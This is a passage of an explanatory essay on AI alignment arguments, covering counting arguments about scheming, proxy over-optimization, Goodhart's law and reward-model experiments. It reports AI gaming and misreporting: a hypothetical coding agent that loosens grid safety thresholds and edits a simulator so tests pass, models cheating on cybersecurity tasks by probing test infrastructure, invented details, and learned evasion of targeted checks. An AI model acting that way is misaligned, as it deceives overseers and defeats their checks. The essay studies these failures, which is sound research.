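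The usual reply is that an AI can know what people value without acting on it, just as a skilled fraudster may understand a victim's hopes well. MIRI's researchers said they had always expected a superintelligence to understand human values, and that the hard part was getting it to care about them. Barnett agreed that they had said so, but his claim was about a step between the two, getting an explicit and usable statement of human values out of a machine. Before 2023 it was reasonable to doubt that anyone could do this before AI became dangerous. In 2008 Yudkowsky had mocked the idea of making a chess program by training a neural network on winning and losing games, and DeepMind's AlphaZero later learned chess in roughly that way.

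Some of the disagreement comes from two meanings of "human values". The phrase can mean what people say when asked about ordinary situations, which a language model can already supply. It can also mean what people would conclude, after ideal reflection, about situations nobody has faced, and there asking a model has the same limits as asking a person. Another reply was that people can already make moral judgements, so it isn't obvious what a machine with the same ability adds. A machine's advantage is that it can judge millions of cases during training, but this also gives the system being trained millions of chances to find cases the judge gets wrong.

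In *Matthew Barnett's Shortform*, a collection of brief posts, Barnett accepts that GPT-4 might predict human morality without caring about it, but he finds it more plausible that good behaviour generalizes, as many other learned abilities do. He adds that this doesn't show that systems smarter than people will be easy to align. How trained models behave is better evidence on this point than what they know.

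Barnett's argument seems to weaken the argument from complexity considerably. If a model can answer most everyday moral questions, the length of a full description of human values is no longer a strong reason to expect failure. His argument is weaker against fragility, because a model that judges ordinary cases as an average person would may still be badly wrong about the extreme futures that intense optimization would produce.

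### Counting possible goals

People may still hit a narrow target if they aim for it. Forethought's *Convergence and Compromise*, the sequel to *No Easy Eutopia*, points out that very few ways of shaping metal produce a flying machine, yet aircraft are common because engineers aim for the shapes that fly.

A counting argument assumes the process that produces an AI doesn't aim this well. Its premise is that most possible goals are bad, and its conclusion is that the AI will probably have a bad one. Carlsmith discussed a version about scheming, in which an AI behaves well during training so that it can pursue other goals later. Almost any long-term goal could motivate a schemer, while a model honestly trying to do its task needs a fairly specific one. So, in some sense, schemers outnumber non-schemers among the models that do well in training.

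Belrose and Pope (2024), in *Counting arguments provide no evidence for AI doom*, replied with a parody. They took a real experiment in which a neural network learned to add four-digit numbers from 992 examples, out of 100 million possible problems. Networks trained on this task learn to solve new problems. But a function that gets those 992 right can give any of 19,999 answers to each of the others, so the functions that fail on most new problems outnumber the rest by a factor too large for standard software to calculate. By counting, one would therefore expect the network to memorize the examples and learn nothing about addition.

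Tom Goldstein and colleagues deliberately produced bad networks that were nearly perfect on their training images and no better than chance on new ones. The internal settings of these networks were often close to those that ordinary training finds. Ordinary training still produced a network that was right on about 98.5% of new images.

Belrose and Pope blame the principle of indifference, the rule that equally unknown possibilities deserve equal probability. Its results depend on how the possibilities are divided up. *counting arguments in ai safety*, a later post, illustrates this with Bertrand's paradox, a puzzle about the probability that a random line across a circle is longer than the side of an equilateral triangle that just fits inside. The answer depends on how you pick the line. It is one third if you choose the two end points at random, one half if you choose the line's distance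 from the centre, and one quarter if you choose its midpoint.

In *Counting Arguments and AI*, Gyges compares MIRI's reasoning to the creationist claim that proteins are too improbable to have evolved. The creationist calculation treats each protein as a single random draw, but evolution builds on proteins that already work. AI developers similarly start from human writing and earlier models. Gyges thinks this process could suddenly go wrong only if developers badly misjudged how large a step they had taken or how well they understood the previous model.

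Carlsmith responded that he put more weight on a looser version of the argument, in which scheming deserves substantial weight unless there is some further reason to rule it out, because there seem to be many ways for a model to end up scheming. He also thought it would have been sensible, before seeing any experiments, to assign a substantial probability to memorization. Other critics noted that researchers spent years developing techniques that made networks generalize well, and that nobody yet has similar techniques for preventing scheming. Belrose defended the essay's title by arguing that "no evidence" fairly describes a negligible amount.

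Several commenters suggested treating the count as a starting point that knowledge of training then corrects. In symbols,

odds of a good goal = (s / (1 − s)) × k

where s is the share of possible goals that are good, and k is how many times more likely training is to produce a typical good goal than a typical bad one. If one goal in a billion is good and training has no preference, the odds are a billion to one against. If training favours good goals by a factor of a billion, the odds are even. Someone who divides up the possible goals differently will get another value of s, but also another value of k, and the final odds stay the same. The count is therefore informative only for someone who has a reason to think that k is small.

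Training removes goals that would make a model perform badly on its training tasks, which is most goals. The remaining goals lead to the same behaviour in training but different behaviour elsewhere, so the training data is consistent with all of them. The parody targeted this ambiguity. The 992 examples were also consistent with both real addition and memorization, but something about how neural networks learn favoured real addition.

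It is less clear whether the same tendency would favour the intended values. Addition is a far simpler rule than one that matches 992 sums and then goes wrong. But if human values are complex, "do what the raters will approve of" could be a simpler rule than "do what is good for people", and a preference for simple rules could favour the wrong one. Complexity may therefore still matter, more because a simpler rule may fit the same data than because a network couldn't store a description of human values. Belrose and Pope object to arguments of this type that "simple" is ambiguous, and that a goal that seems simple to people isn't necessarily easier for a network to learn.

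## How optimization turns a small omission into a large loss

An error in an objective can do far more harm than a random fault, because a system that optimizes the objective searches for outcomes in which the error raises its score. Random faults affect a design in different ways, and some cancel out, but an omission from the objective skews the results in the same direction every time, and skews them further as the system gets better at optimizing.

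### One omitted good

Suppose a town has a budget of 10 to divide between two goods, a and b. An AI system divides the budget using a proxy that counts only a, so it spends all 10 on a. The table compares this with an even split, and with the average result if a fault set the split at random.

| True value | Even split | Average of random splits | Everything on a |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| a + b | 10 | 10 | 10 |
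| √a + √b | 4.47 | 4.22 | 3.16 |
| min(a, b) | 5 | 2.5 | 0 |
| ln a + ln b | 3.22 | 2.61 | falls without limit |

The omission is the same in every row, but the loss depends on how well one good can replace the other. In the first row the goods are perfect substitutes, like two brands of the same flour, so the town loses nothing when one is left out. In the second they are partial substitutes, and the town loses 29% of the value. In the third they are useless apart, like left and right shoes. In the fourth, each halving of a good removes the same amount of value, so the loss grows without limit as the good runs out.

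A random split loses only about 6% in the second row. The system that optimizes the proxy picks the worst possible split in every row but the first, even though the proxy doesn't penalize b.

Most of the loss also comes late. In the second row, moving from an even split to 6 and 4 lowers the value by less than 1%. Moving the last unit, from 9 and 1 to 10 and 0, lowers it by more than all the earlier moves combined. If the town had started with 2 and 8, the system would first have raised the value from 4.24 to 4.47, then lowered it. Someone who watched only the early stages could reasonably conclude that the proxy was good.

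### A theorem about incomplete objectives

*Consequences of Misaligned AI* (Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell, 2021) proves a general version of this result. In its model, a person cares about multiple attributes of the world and always wants more of each. The attributes draw on shared resources, so once those are fully used, more of one attribute means less of another. The person gives a machine a fixed proxy that omits at least one attribute, and the machine keeps raising the proxy score towards the feasible maximum.

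If the machine settles into a final state, every omitted attribute ends up at its minimum. If one were above its minimum, the machine could lower it further, use the freed resources for something the proxy counts, and score higher.

That need not be a disaster, so the main theorem adds two conditions. Choose any level of value, however low. Optimizing any incomplete proxy will eventually bring the true value down to that level or below it, provided that:

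1. for every level of value, the feasible states that are at least that good form a compact set, meaning one that is closed and has limits in every direction;
2. some omitted attribute can fall far enough.

Loosely, the first condition means that changing the world far enough in any direction makes it impossible or bad. The first row of the table fails this condition, since b could fall forever as long as a increased to make up for it. The second row meets the first condition but fails the second, because spending on b can't drop below zero, so the value never falls below 3.16.

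Whether an omission is catastrophic depends mostly on two conditions: that the omitted thing is hard to replace, and that losing it would be very bad. The first is fairly plausible, because Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell show that it follows from a strong form of diminishing returns, along with some technical assumptions. The second varies from case to case. If designers forget about museums, the worst outcome is a world without museums, which would be a sad loss but one people could survive. Forgetting about breathable air would be much worse. So the theorem shows that an omission can be catastrophic when both conditions hold, not that every omission is.

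The theorem also relies on unlimited optimization of a proxy that never changes, and it doesn't estimate how soon the harm begins. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell illustrate this with an online content recommender. Its designers care about advertising revenue, the quality of engagement, the diversity of content and the wellbeing of the community, but their proxy includes only the first two. In the simulation, the true value rises, levels off and then falls. It eventually falls whichever two attributes the designers choose. The fall is limited in this example. The four attributes can add up to at most 20, and if none of them can be negative, the state that maximizes the proxy still has a total of about 14.

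### How much a safe objective has to contain

Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2026), in *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe*, ask how much information about people's preferences an objective must carry to be safe in the hands of a very capable agent. They consider objectives that judge outcomes and ignore how the agent brought them about. In their model, an agent acting at random is useless but harmless, since it takes skill to do serious damage. Their lower bound is

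information needed ≥ D / p

Here p is the greatest chance that a capable agent could bring about any particular outcome, averaged over the circumstances it might face. D measures the gap between the safety threshold and the result of optimizing an unrelated objective. Dividing by p matters because the objective has to pick out an outcome that is both good and attainable, and nobody knows in advance which outcomes will be attainable.

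Suppose the safety threshold is 0.5, an unrelated objective would score about 0.001, and p is one in a billion. Then D is about 4 bits, and the objective needs at least four billion bits, or half a gigabyte. No one could write a list of rules that long. Half a gigabyte is small compared with a neural network that takes up hundreds of gigabytes, although only some of what the network stores concerns people's preferences. Marklund and colleagues consider much larger numbers. They suggest that describing one outcome might take terabytes, and that the agent might need millions or billions of alternatives.

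The weak point is the assumption that the value of one outcome gives no information about any other's. People's preferences aren't like that, since someone who knows that poisoning one river is bad doesn't need separate instructions for the next. Marklund and colleagues acknowledge this limitation and prove a second version, in which the agent generalizes perfectly within clusters of similar outcomes but not at all between clusters. They argue that the requirement would still be very large, but that depends on how many separate clusters human values have, which is the old question of how complex those values are.

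Their example of a failure is more persuasive than the bound. A coding agent runs the software for an electricity grid, and its objective rewards few outages and good results in simulated safety tests. Most outages are protective shutdowns, so the agent loosens the thresholds that trigger them, then edits the simulator so that the tests still pass. The designers could forbid both tricks once they had thought of them, but Marklund and colleagues argue that there are too many possible tricks to list in advance. This is a more specific form of the argument from unknown failure modes.

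### The optimizer's curse

Choosing the option that looks best causes a milder problem even when nobody has left anything out. In *The Optimizer's Curse*, Smith and Winkler (2006) consider three options that are all truly worth zero. An analyst makes an unbiased estimate of each, with a standard deviation of 1, and picks the option with the highest estimate. On average, that estimate is 0.85 too high. With 30 options, the average overestimate is about 2, according to *The Optimizer's Curse and How to Beat It*, an introduction on LessWrong.

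The curse weakens when the options differ in true value. If neighbouring options are 2 standard deviations apart, the analyst picks the best one 92% of the time and the expected disappointment falls to 0.21. The original paper understated this figure as 0.05 because of a simulation error, which Smith and Winkler (2007) corrected after a reader noticed it.

If all the estimates are equally reliable, the option with the highest estimate is usually still the best choice, and the analyst only has to expect less from it. Picking the highest estimate does harm when some estimates are much noisier than others. A commenter on the LessWrong post gives the example of ten boxes of gold coins. One is correctly labeled 50. The other nine each hold 45 coins, but their labels can be off by up to 19 either way, and one of them is labeled 60. Picking the box with the highest label therefore yields five fewer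 coins than picking the box labeled 50. A powerful optimizer faces a similar risk with strange plans, because its estimates are least reliable for them and it has so many of them to compare.

### Goodhart's law

Goodhart's law, named after the economist Charles Goodhart, is usually stated as "When a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure." David Manheim and Scott Garrabrant distinguish four ways this happens. An employer who wants healthy staff, for example, might reward them for the steps their pedometers record.

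- In the regressional form, the person with the highest count yesterday probably had an unusual day. This is the optimizer's curse again.
- In the causal form, healthy people walk more, but making someone with pneumonia walk more won't cure the pneumonia.
- In the extremal form, more walking is good for most people, but someone who walks 60,000 steps every day will probably get injured.
- In the adversarial form, employees attach their pedometers to their dogs.

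According to *Embedded Agency* (2019), the four forms tend to appear in this order as optimization gets stronger. If so, a proxy can pass a test under mild pressure even though the test misses the forms that matter most later. A small bonus might get people to walk more. A large one might mostly lead them to have dogs do the walking, because it makes the same omission worth exploiting.

### Why extreme errors matter more than typical ones

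A proxy's largest errors matter more than its average error in determining whether it is safe to optimize hard. Suppose an answer's proxy score is its true quality plus an independent error, and true quality is normally distributed with a standard deviation of 1.

If the errors follow the same distribution as quality, answers with a proxy score of at least 10 have an average quality of about 5. Quality and error each contribute about half of the score, because two moderately high values are more likely than one extremely high value. Raising the required score to 100 raises the average quality to about 50, so stronger optimization keeps improving quality even though about half of the increase in score comes from error.

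Now suppose large errors are more common, with an error of x or more occurring with probability 1/x³. An error of 10 or more then happens once in a thousand answers, while a quality of 5 or more happens about once in 3.5 million. Nearly every answer that scores at least 10 is therefore an ordinary answer with a huge error, and the average quality of these answers is only about 0.3. Raising the required score to 100 lowers that average to about 0.03, so harder optimization loses the quality that mild optimization gained.

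An error is heavy-tailed if the chance of an extreme value falls more slowly than any exponential curve. *Catastrophic Goodhart* (Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso, 2024) proves that when errors are heavy-tailed, optimization can leave true quality no higher than it was at the start. If errors are instead light-tailed and independent of quality, and quality has no upper limit, stronger optimization can raise true quality indefinitely.

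They studied a common safeguard, a penalty on Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which measures how far a trained model has moved from the original. For each answer, the calculation compares how likely the trained model is to give it with how likely the original was. The divergence is the average logarithm of this ratio over the trained model's answers. With heavy-tailed errors, this penalty can fail completely. Under the same 1/x³ rule, the original model almost never gives an answer that scores a million or more, but a trained model could learn to give one once in 10,000 tries and otherwise behave normally. Its average score would rise by 100, while the divergence would be about 0.003, roughly a sixtieth of the divergence produced by generating two answers and keeping the better one.

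Kwa and colleagues also looked for heavy tails in two reward models, the networks that developers train to predict human ratings. The scores mostly looked light-tailed, though one test on random text was ambiguous. A search for high-scoring gibberish found none worth exploiting under a KL penalty. These results are reassuring, but light-tailed scores only suggest light-tailed errors. The theorem that guarantees good results also assumes that errors are independent of quality, which Kwa and colleagues think is false in practice. Rewards based on real-world quantities, such as profit or audience size, could well have heavier tails, since a few extreme cases often dominate those quantities.

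### Measurements of over-optimization

The classic experiment is in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (Gao, Schulman and Hilton, 2022). Because human ratings are expensive, they used a large reward model in place of human judgement and called its scores the gold reward. They trained smaller proxy models on up to 90,000 comparisons labelled by the large model, then optimized language models against the proxies. They did this using either reinforcement learning or best-of-n, which generates n answers and keeps the one that the proxy scores highest.

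With both methods the gold reward rose and then fell while the proxy score kept climbing. For best-of-n, the gold reward closely followed

R = d(α − βd)

where d is the square root of the KL divergence, and α and β are constants that depend on the proxy. On this curve the reward peaks at half the distance at which all the gains have vanished. Gao and colleagues chose the formula using values of n up to 1,000, and it held up when they went to 60,000. Larger proxies and more data gave higher peaks. If the proxy's errors had been independent and normally distributed, the gold reward would have risen more slowly than the proxy score but would never have fallen, so something worse than the optimizer's curse was involved.

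*Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) reports the same pattern in methods that train on human preferences without a separate reward model. The problem therefore doesn't require an explicit score to exploit.

More recent results are mixed. In *Rent-Seeking Language Models*, Wang, Du and colleagues (2026) trained small models against proxies built from Qwen and Llama language models. By the end, between 41% and 66% of the gain in proxy score was not matched by a gain in gold reward. But the gold reward levelled off and hardly fell, which they attribute to their KL penalty.

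Some abilities changed more than the average. Neither proxy could check facts. The Qwen proxy rewarded confident detail, and models trained on it invented details about nonexistent studies, towns and companies 97% to 100% of the time, compared with 83% to 95% before. The Llama proxy rewarded the appearance of diligence, and models trained on it stopped answering many factual questions and typically explained how to look up the answer instead. One of these models fell from 35% correct answers to 2%.

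These models also tended to agree with a user who suggested a wrong answer. The proxies neither penalized nor rewarded this, and training left it about as common as before. Wang and colleagues conclude that errors grow if the proxy rewards them and persist if it only fails to detect them. This corrects the two-good example, in which every omission gets exploited. An unmodelled factor is dangerous under optimization if neglecting it raises the score, and for many factors it may not.

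Some errors in a proxy reward even help, and *When Errors Can Be Beneficial* (2026) classifies imperfect rewards with this possibility in mind. Models trained on the Llama proxy invented details in only 17% to 30% of cases, far less often than before training, although nobody had designed the proxy to discourage this. But the improvement was a side effect of the same evasiveness that ruined the factual answers.

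*Better Call Reward* (2026) describes a clearer case of decline in a model trained for legal reasoning. The model's proxy score rose during training, but its accuracy on 320 new examples fell by 43 percentage points. It went from right to wrong on 141 of them and from wrong to right on four. Meanwhile, its answers looked more like a lawyer's work because they were longer and had more citations and legal jargon.

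More human ratings help, but slowly. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, show that the greatest possible gain in true reward grows roughly as

√min(log M, K)

where M is the number of comparisons behind the proxy and K is the KL divergence that the developers allow. When data is the limit, going from a thousand comparisons to a million raises the achievable gain by only about 41%. Their experiments, with up to 300,000 comparisons, fit the formula closely. The theory treats the quality of different answers as independent, as Marklund and colleagues do with outcomes, but here the formula also matched real language models.

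None of these systems could do much damage, and the experiments measured the quality of text, not the state of the world. The experiments confirm that optimizing a flawed proxy harder often stops helping and sometimes makes the results much worse. They don't show that the loss grows without limit, as it does in the theorem.

### Optimizing less

If strong optimization causes the trouble, one remedy is to optimize less. MIRI's *New paper: "Quantilizers"* (2015) introduced a proposal for doing this by the researcher Jessica Taylor. Its example is a system whose only goal is to make money on the stock market, even if it causes a crash. A quantilizer would start with a range of ordinary actions, such as those human traders take, rank them by expected profit, and choose at random from, say, the top 1% instead of always taking the best.

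Quantilization is appealing because it limits the risk of harms nobody has thought of. A quantilizer that draws from the top 1% of the ordinary range of actions is at most 100 times as likely to take any given action as a random draw from the whole range. If one ordinary trade in a million would cause a crash, the quantilizer's chance of causing one is at most one in 10,000 per trade, whatever the mechanism. *Embedded Agency* compares this to taking a random apple from a large heap that contains one rotten apple. An optimizer with a flawed idea of a good apple might seek out the rotten one.

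The guarantee covers errors that are rare in ordinary behaviour but does little about common ones. *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* (2026) shows this with a small example in which a system chooses among five possible outputs. When the proxy overrates rare outputs, increasing optimization pressure raises the true reward from 0.31 to 0.67, then lowers it to 0.40. When the proxy overrates an output that is already common, the true reward falls from the start, and one method with only a small optimization budget ends at 0.04.

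The guarantee also weakens with repetition. If each trade has at most a one in 10,000 chance of causing a crash, a system that makes 10,000 independent trades has up to a 63% chance of causing one. A quantilizer also can't do much that people never do, so it would be of little use for problems no one has been able to solve, which is where a very capable system would be most valuable.

Marklund and colleagues prove what they call Goldilocks' law, which says that, under a mild condition, optimizing some proxy by some limited amount gives better results than no optimization, even when the designers can convey only a little about their preferences. But the theorem shows only that the right amount exists. Developers who don't know what their proxy omits can't calculate that amount, and would have to find it by watching for the point where true performance begins to fall.

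### Penalties for unusual behaviour

A KL penalty is a softer way to limit optimization. Gao and colleagues found that, in their setting, it worked much like stopping training early and didn't improve the true reward available at a given divergence. The penalty protects against errors that are mild near ordinary behaviour and get worse farther away, but Kwa and colleagues show that it may not protect against a rare action with an enormous score. It also measures changes in what a system does, not in the results. For example, adding a zero to a payment barely changes the text but makes the payment ten times larger.

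Other penalties apply directly to results. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell prove that if the system keeps every omitted attribute unchanged, any gain in a suitably designed proxy is a real gain. In the town, the system would have to leave b at 5. This would prevent harm, but the system could make improvements only with unspent budget, so it could make none if the budget was already fully spent.

Designers can't tell a machine to preserve attributes they haven't thought of. They can tell it to change as little as possible overall, but this protects unknown attributes only if they depend on something the machine measures. For example, a penalty on visible changes to a river won't stop a system from releasing a colourless poison. Safety margins have the same limit. Penalizing change may also prevent large changes that people want, such as curing a disease.

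### Keeping the objective uncertain

Another proposal is to make the system uncertain about its objective. In *Impossibility and Uncertainty Theorems in AI Value Alignment*, Eckersley argues against giving AI systems a single rigid objective, partly because philosophers have proved that some plausible ethical requirements can't all hold at once. Smith and Winkler's remedy for the optimizer's curse is similar in spirit. They combine each estimate with a prior expectation, which lowers surprisingly high, unreliable estimates the most. In the box example, this would favour the accurate label of 50 over the noisy label of 60.

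A little uncertainty about what matters can prevent a large loss. Suppose the true value in the town is ln a + ln b, and the system assigns a 10% chance to b mattering as much as a and a 90% chance to b not mattering at all. It maximizes expected value by allocating about 0.9 to b. The true value is then 2.11, compared with a best possible 3.22, but this is far better than an unlimited loss. Even if the chance is only 1%, the system allocates about 0.1 to b, and the true value is close to zero.

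At 0%, it spends nothing on b. A system has no reason to protect something that appears in none of the objectives it considers, so this remedy covers doubts about how much known things matter, but not things nobody listed. Designers could include a general suspicion that the list is incomplete, which might lead a system to be cautious or ask for advice, but they would still have to decide how the system should act on it. Several readers of the LessWrong post raised the same difficulty about Smith and Winkler's method, which is only as good as its prior.

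### Updating the proxy during use

People can also change the proxy as they see its effects, which works well under certain conditions in Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's model. At each stage, the person includes the attributes that currently give the most value for the resources they use. The machine improves these for a short time, and then the person revises the list. If the town starts with a split of 2 and 8, the proxy should count a, and the person should stop the machine when the split reaches 5 and 5. The person needs a good sense of what matters most at the moment but doesn't need a complete objective.

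The machine must not waste resources, because one that destroys a lot of b for a tiny gain in a could do great damage before the first update. It must change the world slowly enough for people to react, and must not interfere with the updates. People must also notice when an omitted attribute is falling. The method handles unforeseen errors that are visible, gradual and reversible, but offers little protection against hidden or sudden ones.

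Experiments support the idea but suggest that a single update doesn't last. In *Efficiently Aligning Language Models with Online Natural Language Feedback* (2026), updates brought a proxy back into line with an expert model's judgements. But when the proxy learned only from numerical scores, the language model over-optimized it again within 200 training steps of each update. Proxies that also learned from the expert's written comments were considerably more robust. *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026), a survey, reports that repeated retraining slows over-optimization, but with smaller gains each time.

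Wang and colleagues tested a less resource-intensive form of correction, in which training occasionally replaced the proxy's score with the gold reward and penalized the model if the proxy's score had been too high. For the same expected penalty, frequent small penalties worked better than rare large ones. Checking answers at random was as efficient per check as targeting suspicious ones. With targeted checks, there were also early signs that the model learned to stay just below the threshold that triggered a check. Random checks avoid that weakness and don't require anyone to guess where the problem is, but they still reveal only errors that the checker can recognize.

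## Whether trained neural networks tolerate errors better than rockets do

Much of the argument that small errors ruin complex designs is based on machines with narrow tolerances. Quintin Pope argues in *My Objections to "We're All Gonna Die with Eliezer Yudkowsky"* that trained neural networks tolerate errors far better. He thinks intuitions from rocketry and computer security mislead people about AI, just as intuitions about bouncing balls mislead them about quantum mechanics.

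### Changes that networks survive

Most current language models are transformers, which pass text through a stack of layers, each adjusting the output of the one before. Pope points out that swapping two nearby layers does little harm, whereas a rocket would fail at once if someone swapped a fuel tank with a fin. Security systems can be as sensitive to order as rockets. Websites protect passwords by adding random characters and then scrambling the result, and the random characters are nearly useless if they are added after the scrambling.

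In *The Remarkable Robustness of LLMs*, Lad, Gurnee and Tegmark (2024) tested how well several language models tolerate errors by deleting single layers or swapping neighbouring ones, without retraining. The altered models kept between 72% and 95% of their original accuracy at predicting text, and models with more layers lost less accuracy.

Developers can also do arithmetic on a network's weights, the numbers adjusted during training. They train a copy of a model on some task, then subtract the original weights from the new ones to get a "task vector". Adding this vector to the original model makes it better at the task, and subtracting it makes it worse. Ilharco and colleagues (2022), in *Editing Models with Task Arithmetic*, trained a copy of the language model GPT-2 on toxic text, then subtracted the task vector from the original. The share of toxic outputs fell from 4.8% to 0.8%, and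 the model's general ability to predict text hardly changed.

Pope also cites an experiment in which researchers got good results from an image classifier with nearly 30 million weights by training only 40 numbers. The result is less extreme than it sounds, because each number controls a direction in which many weights move together, and the researchers found these directions by first recording how the weights moved in ordinary training. Still, it suggests that the effective number of dimensions can be tiny. In Fisher's model, an error a tenth as large as the distance to the optimum improves a design with 40 dimensions about 38% of the time, but would practically never improve one with 30 million.

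Pope also notes that researchers can join parts of separately trained networks without retraining them, and that developers can double a model's size or its training data, change nothing else, and usually get a model that works. Doubling a rocket's fuel tanks, by contrast, would probably blow it up.

These results mostly concern the size of the harm. Lad and colleagues' changes still made the models worse, by as much as 28%. This fits the claim that unplanned changes usually hurt, but contradicts the further claim that they ruin the design. Doubling a model's size is different because it often makes the model better, which is much closer to the lucky error that Yudkowsky thought would be surprising in a rocket.

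### Robust abilities and robust aims

One objection is that most of these experiments measured networks' capabilities, while the argument from unknown failure modes is about their goals. Similarly, a rocket sturdy enough to survive a doubled fuel tank would still miss the Moon if someone doubled a number in its navigation program.

Abilities may also be more robust than aims. If a change in training makes a model worse at predicting text, its errors increase and further training corrects them. But if the model acquires a wrong aim that earns the same scores as the intended one, training has no error to correct, and a network that tolerates damage well would keep the wrong aim about as reliably as the right one.

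But the reply doesn't cover everything. Ilharco and colleagues changed what a model tends to say, which is closer to its aims than to its abilities. Pope also argues that developers can instil a tendency roughly in proportion to how much data demonstrates it. There is a vast record of people acting on human values, and none of anyone duplicating a strawberry cell by cell. So he thinks Yudkowsky's strawberry task is a poor test of alignment, and expects values to be easier to teach than an arbitrary narrow goal.

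This seems right for familiar situations. It is less reassuring for a system that can do things nobody has done before, because records of human behaviour cover such actions least.

### The edge of trainability

The learning rate is an exception to the claim that developers can change training settings freely. It determines how much each training step changes the weights, and if it is too high, the weights can grow without limit and training diverges.

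*The boundary of neural network trainability is fractal* (Sohl-Dickstein, 2024) maps the boundary between learning rates at which training succeeds and those at which it fails. Sohl-Dickstein used a network with one hidden layer of 16 units and 272 weights, gave its two sets of weights separate learning rates, and trained it from the same starting point at every combination on a fine grid. He then zoomed in on the boundary about 50 times, doubling the magnification each time. Each image contained almost 17 million training runs. New detail kept appearing across more than ten orders of magnitude in all six versions of the experiment.

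A smooth boundary on a flat map has a fractal dimension of 1, and one so intricate that it fills the map has a dimension of 2. *Mapping the Edge of Chaos* (2025), which extends the work to the kind of transformer used in language models, lists Sohl-Dickstein's values as 1.17 to 1.98. The dimension determines how much it helps to control the settings more precisely. If a developer can set them to within ε, the share of the map where the outcome remains uncertain shrinks roughly as

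ε^(2 − D)

where D is the fractal dimension. The table shows what a thousandfold gain in precision would achieve.

| Fractal dimension | Reduction in the uncertain share |
| --- | --- |
| 1 (smooth) | 1,000-fold |
| 1.17 | about 310-fold |
| 1.55 | about 22-fold |
| 1.98 | about 1.15-fold |

At the top of this range, better control near the boundary gives a developer almost no benefit. Such a boundary can also arise without an elaborate network. *Complex fractal trainability boundary can arise from trivial non-convexity* (2024) found that adding a simple wave to a smooth loss function (the measure of error that training reduces) produces one if the wave is strong enough to create dips where training can get stuck.

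As Sohl-Dickstein explained in *Neural network training makes beautiful fractals* (2024), the best settings are usually close to the boundary between training that converges and training that diverges, because training is fastest at the highest learning rate at which it doesn't diverge. Developers therefore can't stay far from the boundary without slowing training.

This weakens Pope's claim only a little. Away from the boundary, small changes still have small effects, and Sohl-Dickstein says that he chose which regions to examine by hand and that some parts of the boundary aren't fractal. Divergence is also easy to recover from, because the developer can see the loss shoot up and start again with a lower learning rate. The experiment shows that neural networks can be extremely sensitive to a setting, but it doesn't show that their aims are that sensitive.

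### The dispute over the last 1%

Yudkowsky recommends a "security mindset", which roughly means treating every unproven assumption in a design as a place where it may fail. Pope doubts that this habit carries over to AI. A computer security method that blocks 99% of new attacks soon blocks almost none, because attackers adapt to it. But a training method that produces an AI with good values 99% of the time doesn't become less effective with use, because gradient descent (the procedure that adjusts the weights) is not an adversary. Pope considers such a method very close to a full solution.

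He also suggests ways to close the gap, such as training several systems and having them check one another. Suppose each of three systems has a 1% chance of bad values, and the group fails only if at least two are bad. If the systems go bad independently, the group's chance of failure is about one in 3,400. If a tenth of each system's risk comes from a cause that all three share, the chance rises to about one in 800. That is still much lower than the one in 100 for a single system, although systems trained by one company on similar data might share far more than a tenth of their flaws.

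Yudkowsky's argument makes the most sense if 99% accuracy means that a system's objective rates 99% of possible plans correctly and overrates the rest. The chance of encountering at least one overrated plan is 1% if the system considers one plan, 63% if it considers 100 independent plans, and above 99.99% if it considers 1,000. If the overrated plans get the highest scores, a powerful optimizer will almost always choose one.

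Pope replies that a system with good values wouldn't look for plans that violate them. People will do terrible things under enough pain or hunger, but they also try hard to avoid being tortured or starved. He thinks the same could be true of AI. Users often succeeded in attacking ChatGPT with clever prompts, but the model didn't steer ordinary conversations towards prompts that would make it break its rules. An AI might therefore be safe even if it couldn't withstand every possible attack.

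The disagreement is about where the flaw is. A system has a reason to find a flaw in a test, filter or written rule that stands between it and its goal. But if the system is trying to do the right thing and would fail only in rare circumstances, it has a reason to avoid those circumstances.

A rule against cheating can leave gaps, as an experiment with cybersecurity tasks illustrates. *Every Model Cheats* (Kouremetis, 2026) gave 22 models 23 tasks under three sets of instructions. With no instruction against cheating, 37.1% of the passes involved it, such as looking up a published solution. The strictest instructions listed forbidden behaviour and warned that cheating meant automatic failure. They reduced the models' overall tendency to cheat from 33.0% to 8.5%, but four models cheated more after a warning, and the cheating that remained shifted from web searches towards probing the test's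 own infrastructure.

Pope also objects to the security comparison because security experts can tell when they have broken something. Yudkowsky had said on the podcast that people learn security by breaking systems. Pope replies that when an alignment researcher produces a result, everyone disagrees about what it means. His example is "optimization demons", self-reinforcing patterns that might exploit flaws in a training process and take it over. One forum user constructed a case in which gradient descent produced such a pattern in 16 dimensions. About two and a half years later, Ulisse Mini tried a version with 1,000 dimensions and got very different results, which weakly suggested that the problem fades as networks grow. Neither experiment settled whether such patterns would occur in a real network.

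### Surprises that made AI easier

Pope's best-known example of a favourable surprise is that generative adversarial networks (GANs) worked on Ian Goodfellow's first attempt. The alignment researcher Paul Christiano had proposed a complicated recursive way of training AI, and Yudkowsky doubted that six months of work would be enough to make it stable. He argued that in a world where such a scheme worked on the first try, GANs would have too. GANs did work on the first try, so this reason for doubting Christiano's scheme fails, though that doesn't show the scheme would work.

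Oversized networks were a bigger surprise. Classical statistical theory predicted that a network with far more weights than it needed would memorize its training examples and do badly on new ones. The worry was reasonable, since *Understanding deep learning requires rethinking generalization* (Zhang et al., 2017) showed that standard image networks could perfectly memorize random labels for their training pictures. But networks of the same design learned to recognize new pictures when trained on the correct labels. Pope takes this as a warning about seasoned sceptics, who had good theoretical reasons to think deep learning couldn't work and were wrong.

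The third example is closer to the question of aims. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang et al., 2022) describes how OpenAI trained GPT-3 to do what users ask. More than 96% of the instructions in the training data were in English, yet the model also followed instructions in other languages and answered questions about computer code. It had apparently learned something broader than its examples, though it sometimes replied in English to a request in another language.

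All three surprises made AI more useful, but only the last involved a model doing more of what people wanted in situations its trainers hadn't covered. That surprise was about following instructions, which is a modest part of having good values because an AI that follows instructions very well will also follow bad ones.

### Emergent misalignment

Broad generalization can also go badly wrong. In *Emergent Misalignment* (2025), Betley and colleagues took models already trained to be helpful and harmless, and trained them further on 6,000 examples of a narrow task. In each example, a user asked for help with code, and the assistant supplied code with a security flaw without mentioning the flaw. The researchers then asked the models questions unrelated to programming.

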